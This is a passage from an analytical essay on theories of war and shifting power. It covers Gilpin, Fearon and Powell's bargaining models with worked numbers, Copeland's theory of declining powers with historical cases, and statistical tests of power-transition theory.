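Ikenberry, in the *Introduction* to a 2014 collection of essays on Gilpin's book, places both Gilpin and Waltz within realism, the school that stresses power and self-interest, although only Gilpin thought that strong states rule the system. William Wohlforth, one of Gilpin's strongest defenders, thinks scholars were wrong to give Waltz more prominence. If scholars had read the two equally, he argues, they would have been less preoccupied with the balance of power and less puzzled by change.

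Wohlforth has a good case as far as change is concerned. Anarchy is the same in every century, so Waltz's theory is better suited to explaining why wars recur than why one order replaces another. Gilpin's mechanism for this change is uneven growth. Wohlforth (2014) stresses in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* that the mechanism is conditional: capable states tend to build orders if circumstances allow, and their position tends to erode, potentially leading to a major war. This is a fair reading of Gilpin, and it protects him from the charge that the Cold War refuted him by ending without a hegemonic war, but it also means that the peaceful ending cannot count in his favour.

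Barry Buzan makes a broader objection in *Brilliant but now wrong* (2014). He praises Gilpin for attempting a theory of change at all, but calls the result a late Cold War book, centred on the United States as a hegemon bound to decline. Gilpin assumed that the nature of international relations had not changed fundamentally over the millennia. He recognised that the main actors had changed, from city-states and empires to nation-states, but Buzan complains that he omitted that kind of change from the analysis and was left with an apparently endless cycle of hegemonic wars. Nuno Monteiro, reviewing the 2014 essays, sums up the Gilpinian view as "Much change, little progress."

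Gilpin conceded that his model would have to be abandoned if world politics had been transformed, but he argued that nuclear weapons, economic interdependence and a growing sense of global community had not transformed it. Yet he also held that states in the age of empires grew mainly by conquering territory, while modern states grow mainly through trade and investment. If so, conquest now brings smaller gains relative to its alternatives, and by his own rule states should attempt it less often.

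## Bargaining models of why fast power shifts can cause war

Gilpin's rising state compares what it would gain by war with what it would lose. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that this comparison explains why a state might threaten war, but not why its opponent lets the war happen. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on a division close to what the fighting would probably produce. In the earlier example, a state that has a 45 per cent chance of winning 40 units, and would lose 15 by fighting whether or not it won, expects a net gain of 3. A concession worth 4 would satisfy it, and the leader would lose far less by granting it than by fighting.

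A bargain that both sides prefer to war exists whenever fighting would bring losses. If two states dispute a territory worth 1, the stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and war would inflict losses worth 0.1 on each, then fighting is worth 0.6 to the stronger and 0.2 to the weaker. Both prefer any division that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8. A change in the balance of power moves this range but does not eliminate it. Neither parity nor preponderance is therefore enough to explain a war between rational governments without a reason why they failed to reach a bargain.

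States may miss a peaceful bargain because governments hide what they know and have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Russian leaders underrated Japan's army. Japan could not correct them by boasting, since a weak state would boast too, and revealing its war plans would have helped Russia defeat it. Parity may contribute to war by making such misjudgments more likely. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009), a student thesis at MIT, cites William Reed's argument that states find it hardest to judge each other's strength when they are nearly equal.

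In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) doubts that states' ignorance about each other explains enough. In the late 1930s, for example, Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about his aims. Powell focuses on commitment problems, in which one side cannot believe a promise because the other will gain by breaking it. He thinks that even disputes over things nobody can divide, such as a throne or a holy place, are commitment problems. Two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as in a war and none of the destruction, but nothing would stop the loser from fighting anyway.

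### Why the declining state cannot accept a promise

A simple model shows how a shift in power creates this problem. Two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. A discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about the future. At *d* = 0.9, next year's prize is worth 0.9 today, and an endless series of prizes is worth 1/(1 − *d*), or 10. Either state can start a war, and the winner keeps the whole prize every year from then on. The declining state would win with probability *p* this year but only *q* from next year on. War would reduce the declining state's payoff by *c*D and the rising state's by *c*R.

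If the declining state fights now, it can expect *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*D. If it keeps the peace, it can receive at most the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. From next year the rising state could get (1 − *q*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*R by fighting, and it will refuse anything less. That leaves at most *q*/(1 − *d*) + *c*R for the declining state, which discounts this amount by *d* because it arrives a year late. No believable promise can keep the peace if

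*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*D > 1 + *d*[*q*/(1 − *d*) + *c*R],

which simplifies to

*p* − *dq* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*D + *d* *c*R).

Powell states the result more generally: war follows when the rising state's power, measured by what it could secure by fighting, grows in one period by more than the two states would save by avoiding war. (He writes the discount factor as δ and uses *d* for the share of the prize that war destroys.)

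With *d* = 0.9 and costs of 1 for each side, the threshold on the right is 0.29. The table compares several one-year falls in the declining state's chance of winning.

| Fall in chance of winning | *p* − *dq* | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Is war certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.43 | 6.0 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 8.0 | 6.4 | Yes |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.36 | 8.0 | 7.3 | Yes |
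| 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.145 | 4.5 | 5.95 | No |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 0.16 | 6.0 | 7.3 | No |

When the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3, peace would save the two states a combined 2 units. The rising state would willingly cover the declining state's 1.4-unit shortfall from its later gains, but it cannot commit itself to doing so. In this model, whether war is certain does not depend on the rising state passing parity. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 makes war certain even though the declining state stays well ahead. War is not certain when the chance falls from 0.55 to 0.45, although the rising state overtakes the declining one.

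Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily because it expects an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for being left alone, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not blame the war on this fear alone, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, but he thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

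Levy, in *Preventive War*, finds this preventive motive in Morgenthau's balance-of-power theory, Gilpin's theory and Dale Copeland's later theory of declining powers. The commitment problem therefore does not favour one school over the others. But it does count against the idea that danger begins at parity, and it implies that the leader is more likely to attack than the challenger, which Organski expected to be the attacker.

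### When the shift is slow

Suppose the fall from 0.7 to 0.3 takes four years, in steps of 0.1. The value of *p* − *dq* is then 0.16 in the first year and 0.13 in the last, so no step reaches the threshold of 0.29. Peace is possible, but by a narrow margin. The declining state would have to receive the whole prize for four years and about 0.4 of it afterwards. That is worth 6.06 to it, while fighting is worth 6.

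Peace is harder to sustain in Fearon's own model because the rising state makes every demand and leaves the declining state only what it could get by fighting. The declining state therefore receives none of the later savings from peace. The threshold drops to (1 − *d*)(1 + (1 − *d*)*c*D), or 0.11, and even the four-year decline brings war at the outset. Whether a moderately fast shift causes war thus depends on how hard the rising state will bargain once it is stronger. If the declining state starts with a 0.7 chance of winning, a single fall of more than about 0.24 makes war certain however the two states bargain. If the single fall is less than about 0.04, the rising state can always concede enough to prevent war.

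Kim and Morrow argued against Organski that states should meet a predictable shift with gradual concessions. They are right about slow shifts. If the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 by 0.01 a year, it can take 0.79 of the prize in the first year, 0.78 in the second and so on, and both states do better than they would by fighting. But concessions cannot compensate the declining state for a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 in one year, because it would need at least 2.4 times the whole prize in the first year, which is more than the rising state can give.

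Industrial growth usually shifts power slowly. In the earlier example of an overtaking, where one economy grows by 5 per cent a year and the other by 2, the leader's share of their combined power falls by less than 0.01 a year. If its chance of winning falls at the same rate, the shift is too small to meet even Fearon's lower threshold. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". This is a serious difficulty for using the commitment problem to explain Organski's wars. The model seems better suited to sudden changes, such as a state's first nuclear weapon or perhaps a breakthrough in artificial intelligence.

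Colin Krainin addresses this difficulty by finding that slow shifts can also cause war if they last long enough. The inequality above covers only the next year's shift, whereas a declining state may consider all its later losses. If the four-year decline in the example had a fifth step of 0.1, the declining state's chance of winning would end at 0.2. Each step would still fall short of 0.29. Yet even if the rising state handed over the whole prize for five years and then gave the most it could credibly promise, peace would be worth only 5.87 to the declining state, less than the 6 it expects from fighting.

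If the declining state's chance of winning a war instead falls half as fast, in steps of 0.05, a peaceful bargain exists even if that chance eventually reaches zero. So a longer decline can make up for some lack of speed, but a long, slow decline is not necessarily as dangerous as a fast one.

### Patience and the cost of war

More patient leaders of a declining state react to smaller shifts because they care more about what the state will lose later. If *d* rises from 0.9 to 0.98 while the costs stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.29 to about 0.06, and every step of the four-year decline exceeds it. In other settings, patience usually helps people cooperate.

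Part of this effect comes from treating the losses from war as a one-time amount, which becomes almost negligible next to an endless series of prizes. Powell prefers to assume that war destroys a fixed share of every future prize. If that share is *f* and both states are very patient, war is certain when the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than *f*/(1 − *f*). If war destroys a fifth of each prize, the fall must exceed 0.25; if it destroys half, the fall must exceed 1, which is impossible. This strengthens deterrence theorists' reply to Kugler and Zagare because it accounts for how destructive a nuclear war would be.

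Powell shows that two other dangers work the same way. One is the advantage of striking first. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to attack, which shifts power towards that opponent. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, patient states are certain to fight when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks than if its opponent does. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. European leaders before 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons.

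The other danger arises when the disputed territory is a source of military strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon found that states can avoid war over such territory if they can hand it over in small enough pieces, because each concession then shifts power only slightly. Some territory, such as a mountain pass, is harder to divide. In Fearon's version even a small jump in power can cause war between very patient states, but Powell attributes this to the cost of war approaching zero. If war instead destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump again has to exceed 0.25.

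A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reasons to attack it. Balance-of-power diplomacy may therefore have prevented some wars by slowing shifts in power, whether or not equality deters war. But a growing population or a productive economy is much harder to hand over than a province.

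War can also become attractive without any shift in power. Powell notes that deterrence costs money every year, whereas a successful war might remove the need for it. If holding off a rival costs a state 0.2 a year indefinitely, the total at *d* = 0.9 is 2, and the state might prefer a war it expects to cost less. President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Gilpin's overstretched leader faces a similar choice, although Eisenhower's decision not to attack shows that the expense does not always lead to war.

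All of these results rely heavily on the assumption that war settles the dispute for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of the commitment problem do not adequately explain how fighting resolves it if both states survive. Germany lost the First World War and was strong enough to start another world war within 21 years. A leader who expects a defeated rival to recover has less to gain from a preventive war and may face the same problem again.

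### Hidden armament

The simple model treats the shift in power as outside both states' control. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* (which shares its title with Kim and Morrow's article), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro let the rising state decide whether to arm. If everyone can see that decision, peace prevails. The rising state does not start building a decisive weapon because doing so would provoke an attack. The speed of the shift preserves peace in this case because it makes the threat of attack believable.

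War becomes possible when a state can arm in secret. The state may hope to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and they may attack because they suspect it is building one. Suppose a rival would lose 20 units by accepting the new weapon and 5 by fighting a preventive war. Attacking is worthwhile once the rival thinks the chance of a secret programme exceeds 25 per cent. If it would lose only 2 units by fighting, the threshold is 10 per cent.

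The model therefore predicts that the more effective preventive war is, the more it discourages states from arming, and the more likely it is that a state that is attacked was not arming. In the example, a rival that attacks when it sees a 10 per cent chance that the other state is arming will be wrong nine times out of ten. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern, since it failed to find the weapons that its leaders had used to justify it. But it is weak support for the model because it is only one case and had several possible motives.

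Debs and Monteiro conclude that Fearon and Powell overestimated the importance of commitment problems and underestimated that of imperfect information. Their argument is strongest for weapons programmes, which governments choose and can hide. It applies less well to decades of economic growth, which a government can hardly conceal and would not willingly give up, so the older commitment-problem model remains more useful there.

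### Statistical tests of speed

Testing these models is difficult because they depend on what leaders expect, while most datasets record only the power that states already have. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that, in pairs of states, when one state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other was more likely to start a war against it.

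Their result supports the preventive motive better than a test of past growth could, because it concerns expected shifts in power and identifies who attacks whom. It does not by itself show that the speed of the expected shift matters more than its total size. A statistical forecast may also differ from what leaders believed. If a government overrates its rival's growth, as the Spartans may have done with Athens, it may attack when, according to the forecast, it has no reason to.

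Fogg directly tested whether the speed of power shifts affects the probability of war, using more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001. He measured power by CINC and adjusted for how much the states in each pair mattered to each other, based on their strength and the distance between them. War was more likely when relative power changed faster. He also found that the dissatisfied state did not usually provoke the wars that accompanied power transitions, which fits the idea that declining states often strike first.

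These findings deserve some caution, partly because they come from a student thesis. CINC also includes troops and military spending, which governments increase when they expect to fight, so a rapid shift in the index may be a sign of a coming war rather than its cause. There is also less independent evidence than the large number of observations suggests, since one country's sudden growth changes its position relative to every other country in the data.

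Tests that rely on CINC also miss sudden shifts in power from new alliances, although Kim and Morrow concluded from their statistical analysis that researchers must count allies' support.

The model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) predicts that an unlikely but extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a likely but moderate one. The paper's statistical evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, supports a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

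Historical data may also understate the danger of fast shifts. If Debs and Monteiro are right, states avoid visible armament programmes that would provoke an attack, so the most dangerous shifts rarely enter the record. Many of the rapid shifts that do appear may be ones that rivals could not stop or did not greatly fear. The statistical relationship between speed and war could therefore be weak even if states strongly fear sudden change. To find out whether they do, researchers would need evidence about the programmes that governments considered and abandoned.

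## Copeland's theory of war by declining powers

Bargaining models explain why a government might fight to forestall its own decline, but most great powers eventually decline, and few start a major war because of it. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland tried to identify those that do. He defines a major war as an all-out war among a system's great powers that could destroy at least one of them as a state. According to his dynamic differentials theory, the attacker is usually the state with the strongest armed forces, once its leaders believe that its decline will be steep and irreversible. The "differentials" are gaps in power between states, and they are "dynamic" because Copeland considers how leaders expect the gaps to change as well as their current size.

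Copeland assumes that leaders are rational, want security above all, and cannot be sure what other states will want in future. He leaves out greed, ideology and grievance. Wei Zongyou (2002), in a Chinese review essay on the book, explains that Copeland wanted a theory of every major war in history, and so set aside causes that are elusive or short-lived.

### Three kinds of power

Copeland defines military power as the force a state can use now and economic power as its total output. Potential power is whatever could raise that output later, such as a large population, raw materials, unused farmland, and the education and technology to exploit them.

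A state that leads in military, economic and potential power has little to fear from a rival's military build-up, because it can outspend the rival. A state that leads only in military power is much more vulnerable. Suppose it produces 100 units a year and spends 20 on its forces, while its rival produces 150 and spends 15. If the rival starts to spend a fifth of its output too, it will spend 30, and the first state must devote 30 per cent of its output to keep level. If the rival then industrialises and doubles its output, the figure becomes 60 per cent, which hardly any government could sustain for long. The first state's leaders can foresee this while their army is still the strongest, and Copeland considers leaders in that position the most likely to gamble on war.

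### Why the number of great powers matters

Copeland thinks a declining state in a multipolar system, which has three or more great powers, will start a major war only if it has a marked military lead over each of the others. Suppose five states have 20 units of power each. One attacks another and wins, losing half its strength in the fighting and gaining 5 units from the conquered state. It now has 15 units and ranks fourth, behind the three states that stayed out and still have 20 each. It would have done worse if they had joined against it.

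A bipolar system has only two great powers. If each has 50 units and the attacker again loses half its strength, it ends the war with at least 25 and no serious rival. A state merely equal to its opponent may therefore attack, and so may a somewhat weaker one if it expects its chances to get worse.

This puts Copeland at odds with Waltz, who thought systems with two great powers were more stable than those with several. On this point he sides with older balance-of-power writers, who pointed out that a threatened state in a bipolar system has no strong ally to turn to. But he thinks both they and Waltz relied too much on how power was distributed at a single moment.

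### Firmness and restraint

Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists five options for a declining state, from hardest to softest: start a war, start a crisis, deter and contain the rival, do nothing, or conciliate it. In Copeland's theory, leaders choose the option that gives their state the best chance of survival. Firmness may slow the decline, for example by winning a valuable base or keeping the rival out of a region, but it also makes an accidental war more likely. Restraint reduces that danger but leaves the rival free to grow, and perhaps to attack when it is stronger.

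The choice depends on whether firmness would halt the decline, how likely it is to cause a war nobody wanted, and how likely the rival is to attack later. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of surviving a major war now, but only a 40 per cent chance if its rival attacks later. A crisis has a 20 per cent chance of turning into war now. A crisis that ends peacefully gives the state a 90 per cent chance of survival if it halts the decline, but otherwise leaves the state no better off than if it had conciliated.

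| Chance that the rival attacks later | Would a crisis halt the decline? | Survival if the state conciliates | Survival if it starts a crisis | Survival if it attacks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 94% | 86% | 70% | Conciliate |
| 30% | Yes | 82% | 86% | 70% | Start a crisis |
| 60% | Yes | 64% | 86% | 70% | Start a crisis |
| 60% | No | 64% | 65% | 70% | Attack |

Attacking is best only when leaders think that the rival will probably attack later and that nothing short of war will stop its growth, so Copeland stresses decline that is both deep and inevitable. Fear of accidents also affects the choice. If the crisis in the second row had an even chance of ending in war, the state would have only an 80 per cent chance of survival and would do better to conciliate.

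A state may therefore end up in a major war it did not initially want. Wikisum lists several ways this can happen. For example, a government may provoke a crisis, fail to get its way and fight because backing down would make it look weak, or it may strike first because it expects an attack at any moment. Levy cites research by Dan Reiter showing that such pre-emptive wars are very rare, so most of Copeland's cases must involve longer-term fears.

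### The disagreement with Organski

Organski expected a dissatisfied challenger to attack around the time it overtakes the leader. Copeland expects the strongest military power to attack out of fear, after it has peaked but while it is still ahead, even if it accepts the existing rules. Like other critics of Organski, he thinks a rising state should wait, even if it wants status rather than security.

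Copeland directs this criticism at both Organski and Gilpin, but it is unfair to Gilpin, who listed preventive war among a declining leader's options. Some of Organski's followers also reply that the rising state usually provokes a power transition war even when it does not start it. Fogg attributes this view to Lemke, though Fogg's own figures pointed the other way.

Organski and Copeland also use the word "dominant" differently. Organski regards Britain as the dominant state in both world wars and Germany as the challenger that had overtaken it. Copeland calls Germany dominant because it had the strongest army, and he compares it with Russia, whose potential power was much greater. Germany was thus rising relative to Britain but declining relative to Russia. To decide between the theories, a historian has to find out whether German leaders had Britain or Russia in mind.

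Copeland thinks the evidence of Organski's school supports him. Organski and Kugler found that both world wars began after Germany had passed Britain but before Germany's coalition had caught up with Britain's. Copeland infers that everyone now agrees that Germany was stronger than any single opponent and faced a coalition of about equal strength. The remaining dispute is over why Germany attacked at such risk. Copeland regards "dissatisfaction with the status quo" as an ad hoc answer, but it is no more ad hoc than "fear of decline" if researchers can measure dissatisfaction before the war begins.

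### Athens, Carthage, Hitler and Cuba

Copeland finds that a declining great power brought on each of the seven major wars he studied from before 1900. In three of them, including the wars between Sparta and Athens and between Carthage and Rome, two roughly equal powers dominated the system. He cites these three as evidence against the view that equality keeps the peace.

He bases the Spartan case, as Gilpin did, on Thucydides' account of Sparta's fear of Athens. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the war, the Spartans gave every reason except this fear, including religious curses. Yet Thucydides also reports that King Archidamus, an experienced commander, asked the assembly to wait two or three years so that Sparta could build up its funds and fleet. Some historians put more of the blame on Corinth, Sparta's ally, which pressed for war and hinted that it might leave the alliance.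 Copeland's theory can account for Corinth's role, since losing its ships would have hastened Sparta's decline.

Copeland treats Carthage as the declining power in the Second Punic War, which began in 218 BC. Carthage had lost Sicily and Sardinia to Rome, and Rome had much larger reserves of men. The Greek historian Polybius counted more than 700,000 Romans and allies able to bear arms, whereas Hannibal reached Italy with about 26,000 soldiers. These figures illustrate what Copeland means by potential power. But Polybius also listed Carthage's recent successes in Spain among the causes of the war, because they had given the Carthaginians confidence. Carthage may have been enjoying a brief recovery within a long decline, which Copeland allows for, or it may have gone to war simply because it felt strong again.

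Germany in 1939 is a more important case because the sources are much better. The Soviet Union had about twice as many people as Germany and more than thirty times as much land, and it was industrialising quickly. In a 1936 memorandum, Hitler warned that Soviet military resources were growing every year. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany must act by 1943–45, because after that other countries' rearmament would erode its lead. Copeland adds that many generals who cared little for Nazi racial doctrine shared the fear of Russia. As evidence of Germany's military lead, he cites Jacek Kugler and William Domke's estimate that Germany was almost twice as strong as Britain and France combined in 1939–40. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, since the Allies had more tanks than Germany in May 1940 and lost largely because they were outmanoeuvred.

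The fourth case, the Cuban missile crisis, did not become a war. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Copeland argues that President Kennedy chose to bring on a crisis with a naval blockade because the missiles would weaken America's nuclear position once they were operational. Recordings of Kennedy's meetings partly support this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the missiles would change the strategic balance substantially, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they would not change it at all. Kennedy also worried about how he would look at home and abroad if he did nothing. Soviet behaviour fits the theory at least as well, since Moscow had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington and could narrow the gap quickly by placing shorter-range ones in Cuba.

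Copeland chose the wars and crises he studied, so they cannot settle whether his theory is right, however closely he reads the documents. In a 2001 review of *The Origins of Major War*, William Reed praised the book's range and judgment but found only "some evidence" for its explanation. One reason for caution is that decline is easy to find. In a system of five great powers, each state can compare itself with four rivals in three kinds of power, which makes twelve comparisons. Almost any state will be losing ground in at least one of them. Copeland's requirements of deep decline and military superiority reduce the number of states that qualify, but he judged whether each state met them after he knew who had attacked.

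### Fear of decline as one motive among several

Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, had given fear of decline a more modest role. He argued that a shift in power can create a preventive motive for war, but that this motive may not be strong enough to cause one. It is stronger when leaders expect to decline faster, to end up further behind, and to face a war later anyway. Copeland's calculation includes similar judgments, but he thinks they are usually enough to explain a major war, while Levy leaves room for other causes. Defensive realists, who think states can usually find security through moderate policies, would go further than Levy and doubt that states which want only security will fight at all, unless leaders badly misread a threat or domestic politics pushes them towards expansion.

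Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, tested how often the preventive motive was present when states fought and whether it made war more likely. He found that it was often present but had no consistent statistical effect, which is a serious problem for the view that declining states are generally dangerous. Copeland can reply that his claim is only about major wars and militarily dominant states, and that an average over many ordinary pairs of states could hide the effect. This narrower claim, however, rests more heavily on his nine major wars. Unlike Lemke, Bell and Johnson later found an effect when they used forecasts of future power.

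Hitler's case shows why a leader's talk of decline is hard to interpret. In *Mein Kampf* (1925–26), he called for conquering land in the east, before Stalin's industrial drive began. A New York Review of Books review of Gerhard Weinberg's history of the war's origins describes Weinberg's Hitler as bent on war for its own sake and frustrated when Britain forced a compromise on him in September 1938. Talbot Imlay, in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable (2011) on a book about the arms race of the 1930s, attributes Hitler's decisions to "his burning impatience to get on with the task of empire-building."

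These historians make the stronger case about Hitler's aims. Fear of other countries' rearmament may still explain why he hurried, and the generals' fear of Russia may explain why so few of them resisted. The 1937 meeting supports both readings, because Hitler first said that Germans needed more living space and only then argued that time was short. A leader who wants a war for other reasons has a strong incentive to tell cautious officers that it will be harder to win later. Private documents are therefore better evidence than speeches, but they too may record an attempt to persuade.

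### Whether democracies are different

Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that only non-democratic great powers fight preventive wars against rising rivals. He thought a declining democracy accommodates a democratic challenger and forms defensive alliances against a non-democratic one. If he is right, Copeland was wrong to leave domestic politics out of his theory.

American policy after 1945 seems to fit both Schweller's theory and Copeland's. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and knew the monopoly would end, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* quotes President Truman's description of preventive wars as "weapons of dictators" rather than of democracies. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of 1950, also warned that many Americans would find the idea repugnant. Copeland's theory predicts the same restraint without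 reference to democracy, because the United States was far ahead in economic power and could contain its rival and rebuild any lead it lost.

The Carnegie Council contrasts the 2003 invasion of Iraq with this American tradition. Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt, the subject of Levy and Gochal's *Democracy and Preventive War* (2001), is also hard for Schweller to explain. It came a year after Egypt arranged to buy large quantities of Soviet-bloc weapons. Schweller's defenders can answer that neither Egypt nor Iraq was a great power. That answer preserves the claim about great powers, but it makes it less likely that democratic values are what restrain governments, because a public that objects to preventive war on principle should object to attacking weak countries too. The expected losses from fighting a strong opponent may explain more of the restraint.

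### Decline without war

The Soviet Union in the 1980s had nearly all the features that Copeland associates with a danger of war. It was about equal to the United States in military power, but its economy was much smaller and barely growing, and it was falling behind in electronics. The system was bipolar, so on his theory even a near-equal state might attack. Instead, Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, announced in 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops, and in 1989 let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

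Copeland's calculation can account for this. Nuclear weapons left the Soviet Union almost no chance of surviving a major war, but they also made a later American attack very unlikely. Gorbachev could hope to revive the economy by spending less on arms and trading more with the West, so conciliation was more likely than firmness to slow the decline. Responsible Statecraft notes that Copeland's later *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) follows the great powers up to the end of the Cold War. The book gives much more weight to trade expectations, and a declining state that expects trade to improve has less reason to fight.

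This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If decline can lead to attack, crisis or conciliation, depending on how leaders judge the risks, a peaceful decline does not count against Copeland unless a researcher can show how leaders judged those risks beforehand. The Soviet case shows that a government with a huge army can see its power decline and decide that fighting would only make things worse, but it does not show that fear of decline was harmless before nuclear weapons.

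## Statistical tests of whether war follows when challengers catch up

Copeland's hand-picked cases cannot show how often a shift in power leads to war. A statistical test must also count the shifts that did not lead to war. Jacek Kugler and A. F. K. Organski gave a well-known count of this kind in *The Power Transition* (1989), a review of their research. They sorted 20 pairs of leading states by the distribution of power within each pair and noted which pairs had fought a major war.

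| Distribution of power within the pair | Pairs | Pairs that fought a major war |
|---|---|---|
| One state preponderant | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity, with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

There are 15,504 ways to choose five pairs from 20, and 252 of them include only pairs from the ten overtakings. If the five wars had fallen on the 20 pairs at random, the chance that all five would be among the overtakings would therefore be 252/15,504, or about 0.016. Researchers commonly treat a probability below 0.05 as too low to attribute to chance.

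This calculation assumes that the 20 cases are independent, and the way Organski and Kugler chose them makes that doubtful. They first made the count for *The War Ledger*, where they measured power by gross national product, which is close to GDP. The pairs consist of contenders, the few states strong enough to compete for first place. *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (Organski and Kugler 1986) describes the wars as conflicts in which major powers took an active part, made an all-out effort to win, or stood to lose territory or population. It lists four: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars.

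The five warring pairs are not independent results, because they come from only four wars and each world war supplies more than one pair. Germany's wars with Russia and Britain in August 1914, for instance, began within days of each other and grew out of the same crisis. If the five pairs stood for only three separate outbreaks, the chance that all three would fall among the overtakings would be 0.105. With two outbreaks it would be 0.24. These figures are rough, because the peaceful pairs overlap too.

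The ten pairs without an overtaking are also too few to show that such pairs are safe. Even if each pair had a 26 per cent risk of war, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of them fought.

Organski and Kugler found that overtaking predicted war among contenders but not among the great powers as a whole. According to *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (Kim 1992), Organski also thought that large, sudden shifts in power would become less likely once every state had industrialised, and that scholars would then need a new theory.

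### Extending the test to all great powers

In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988), Houweling and Siccama raised "very serious objections" to Organski and Kugler's procedure and ran the test again. One objection was that the test periods depended on when wars had occurred. Organski and Kugler had looked at roughly the 20 years before each war, because they thought power needed that long to shift. Houweling and Siccama instead divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight fixed periods, most of them about 20 years long, leaving out the world wars. They took their figures for power from a different dataset, by Charles Doran and Wes Parsons, and counted every war with at least one great power on each side.

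Houweling and Siccama (1992) report the results in *Escalation to world war*. Each case is one pair of states in one period, and the two states count as equal if their shares of power differ by 20 per cent or less.

| Distribution of power within the pair | All great powers: pairs at war | Three or four strongest states: pairs at war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, no overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
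| Overtaking | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

War was about twice as common where one great power overtook the other. Equality without overtaking made almost no difference, which counts against both the view that equal power deters war and the view that it is dangerous in itself. When Houweling and Siccama narrowed their definition of equality to a gap of 10 per cent, one of ten equal pairs fought. At 5 per cent only two pairs qualified, and neither fought. These results are consistent with balance-of-power theory but rest on too few cases to support it.

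Overtaking also leaves most of the fighting unexplained. Of the 33 warring pairs among all the great powers, 21 fought in a period when neither state overtook the other. The fit is closer among the strongest states, where eight of the 11 warring pairs fought in a period when one state overtook the other.

But Houweling and Siccama's lists of which states fought in which period imply that those 11 pairs came from only five wars: three from each world war, two each from the Crimean and Korean wars, and one from the Franco-Prussian War. If we count periods instead of pairs, the evidence nearly disappears. At least one of the strongest states overtook another in seven of the eight periods, and there was a war among the strongest states in five of those seven. The eighth period, 1876–95, had neither an overtaking nor a war. If five war periods had fallen at random among the eight, the chance that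 they would all have missed 1876–95 is three in eight.

The case for overtaking therefore depends on comparing pairs of states within the same period, which provides some evidence. On Doran and Parsons's figures, Germany passed both Britain and the Soviet Union between 1920 and 1939, and later fought both. It also fought the United States, though neither had passed the other in that period.

One coding rule weakens the result further. Houweling and Siccama counted it as an overtaking when a state joined the list of great powers with a higher score than an existing member. The United States joined in 1900 and China in 1950, the year its troops entered the Korean War, but neither had suddenly grown past its rivals in the year it joined. The rule also counts America's war with Germany in 1917 as following an overtaking, although historians usually attribute American entry mainly to German submarine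 attacks.

Houweling and Siccama were more confident about their results for single states than for pairs. Among the strongest states, 14 of the 20 that were involved in an overtaking during a period also went to war with another leading state, compared with two of the eight that were not. They attributed most of the six peaceful exceptions to the conservative alliance of monarchies after 1815 and to nuclear deterrence after 1945. Both explanations are historically reasonable, but they offered them after seeing the results, and the second contradicts Organski, who denied that nuclear weapons deter war.

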